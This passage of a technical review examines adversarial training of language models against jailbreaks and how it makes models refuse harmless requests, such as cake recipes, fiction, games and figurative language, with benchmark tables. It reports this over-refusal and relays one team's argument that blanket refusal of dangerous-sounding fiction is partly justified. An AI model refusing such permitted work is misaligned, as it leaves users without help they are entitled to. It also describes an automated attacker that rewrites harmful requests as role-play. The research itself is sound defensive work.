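A model can also learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their content, since the harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give detailed instructions". To measure this, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the same style, including requests for a bicycle-building guide and a chocolate cake recipe. R2D2 answered only 42.5%, while CAT on Zephyr answered nearly all. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT answered 65% and CAPO 90%, even though CAPO trains on no ordinary conversations.

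In a benchmark with more varied phrasing, many prompts may not contain such a model's trigger. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest this is why R2D2 can look useful on MT-Bench, which does use the chat template.

A model can pass the command test and still over-refuse other kinds of prompts. *MIXAT* reports that Zephyr trained with CAT answered 97.5% of the same 40 commands but only 50.8% of XSTest. The commands ask about innocent topics using the grammar of harmful requests, while XSTest prompts contain alarming words that are harmless in context. R2D2 answered only 30.0% of the commands and 33.6% of XSTest.

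The choice of baseline can also hide part of the drop in accuracy. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, its score on the easier science questions rose by 9.4 points. With the attack, the score was 2.6 points below the original model's and 12 points below that of the model trained without attacks. On MMLU the baseline hardly matters, because the drop is 1.4 points by one comparison and 1.3 by the other.

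### Varying ε and β

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying both the radius ε and the setting β, which fixes CAPO's target and ranged from 0 to 0.5. As a proxy for robustness, they used the loss on the harmful answer after a GCG attack. A high loss means the harmful answer stayed unlikely.

CAPO's target is 1/(2β), so a smaller β requires a much larger change. The odds in favor of the safe answer have to grow to 2.7 times their original value with β = 0.5, and to about 22,000 times with β = 0.05.

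The results match this. As β rose from its lowest value to 0.5, the GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%, close to the original Gemma's 38.9%. At the lowest β, the model had become more robust but scored about as well as guessing would on MMLU's four-option questions.

The evidence on ε is less clear because the paper's main text and appendix conflict. According to the main text, a larger ε makes the model more robust and less useful. The appendix describes the opposite, with the GCG loss falling from 14.9 to nearly zero and MMLU rising from zero to 39% as ε grows from 0.0125 to 0.1.

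Neither version fits all the other results. A score of zero at the smallest radius would be strange, because training without any attack barely changed MMLU. It would also be strange at the largest radius, unless β was different, because the standard CAPO model scored 37.5% with a radius of 0.1. The sweep supports a trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but it does not show which radius is too large.

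A developer can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues multiplied the trained adapter's contribution to the weights by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Above 1, the models quickly became less useful, mainly because they refused too much. Between 0.5 and 1, the MixAT model kept good robustness and lost little usefulness. Changing the factor requires no further training, so a developer can measure compliance at several settings and choose one.

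### Open-ended answers

The losses look largest when a judge compares whole answers. The table gives each model's win rate before training, measured against an older OpenAI model, and the points it lost with CAT and ER-CAT. The win rates come from Fu and Wang's *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

| Model | Win rate, undefended | Lost with CAT | Lost with ER-CAT |
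|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 40.2 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 22.2 | 23.6 |

CAT costs 35 points on average and ER-CAT costs 32, with the gain coming only from Vicuna and Mistral.

CAT lowers Mistral's win rate on a preference test from 91% to 16%. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained an earlier version of Mistral with CAT, its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell only from 54.3% to 50.7%. The settings differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they show that a preference score can fall much more than a knowledge score.

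A win rate counts refusals and vague or clumsy answers together, because both almost always lose the comparison. Fu and Wang do not report refusals separately, so it is unclear how much of the loss a developer could recover by reducing over-refusal alone.

### Which harmless requests the models refuse

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of refusals after adversarial training. Its method uses reinforcement learning, not PGD, to train one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that they get past Llama 3.1 8B. It then trains Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. The table shows the trained Llama model's results on XSTest, with 25 requests of each type.

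| Type of harmless request | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 40% |
| Safe targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

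The model answered 44% of all 250 requests. *MIXAT* reports that the undefended Llama 3.1 8B answers 94%, MixAT's version 59% and CAT's version 73%. With 25 requests per type, each request changes the rate by four percentage points, so small differences between rows could be due to chance, but the gap between 96% and 8% is much too large for that.

Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacks. Their attacking model started without any jailbreak templates but settled on stories, role-play and hypothetical scenarios because these worked. Llama then learned to treat such framings as signs of a harmful request. This explains why it refused requests about games and fictional characters, but it also refused 76% of requests that used figurative language, which is not role-play. The model seems to react to alarming words as well as to fictional settings.

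They argue that these refusals are partly justified, since most jailbreaks that circulate online involve some kind of pretending. Refusing all dangerous-sounding fiction blocks that whole family of attacks. The model also refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe requests. How acceptable the trade-off is depends on the users. A bank's customer-service assistant would rarely need to discuss a murder in a video game, but a crime novelist would have little use for a writing assistant that refuses to do so.

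Besides the refusals, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. The drop came mostly from questions that require reasoning, and much less from coding and extracting information from text.

The same model refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca requests. Its last training stage had used as many Alpaca examples as refusals, so it was well trained to answer requests of this kind. CAT, which trains on ordinary conversations, has a similar gap between everyday and borderline requests. Training on ordinary conversations apparently keeps a model answering ordinary questions but doesn't teach it to tell a harmless request from a harmful one that resembles it.

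Training on borderline requests may therefore reduce over-refusal more directly. Coalson and Hong included 200 harmless XSTest requests in the training data for their own defense, which repeatedly removes the internal signals a model uses to refuse and trains it to refuse without them. Their five models answered an average of 80% of the remaining 50 requests, compared with 46% for CAT and 61% for latent adversarial training. The training and test requests came from the same benchmark, so some of this advantage may not carry over to borderline requests written by other people.

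They also varied the weight of the harmless examples when training Gemma 2 2B. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests the model answered from 41% to 94.5%, while average attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. For this defense, at least, most of the over-refusal could be removed with very little loss of protection.
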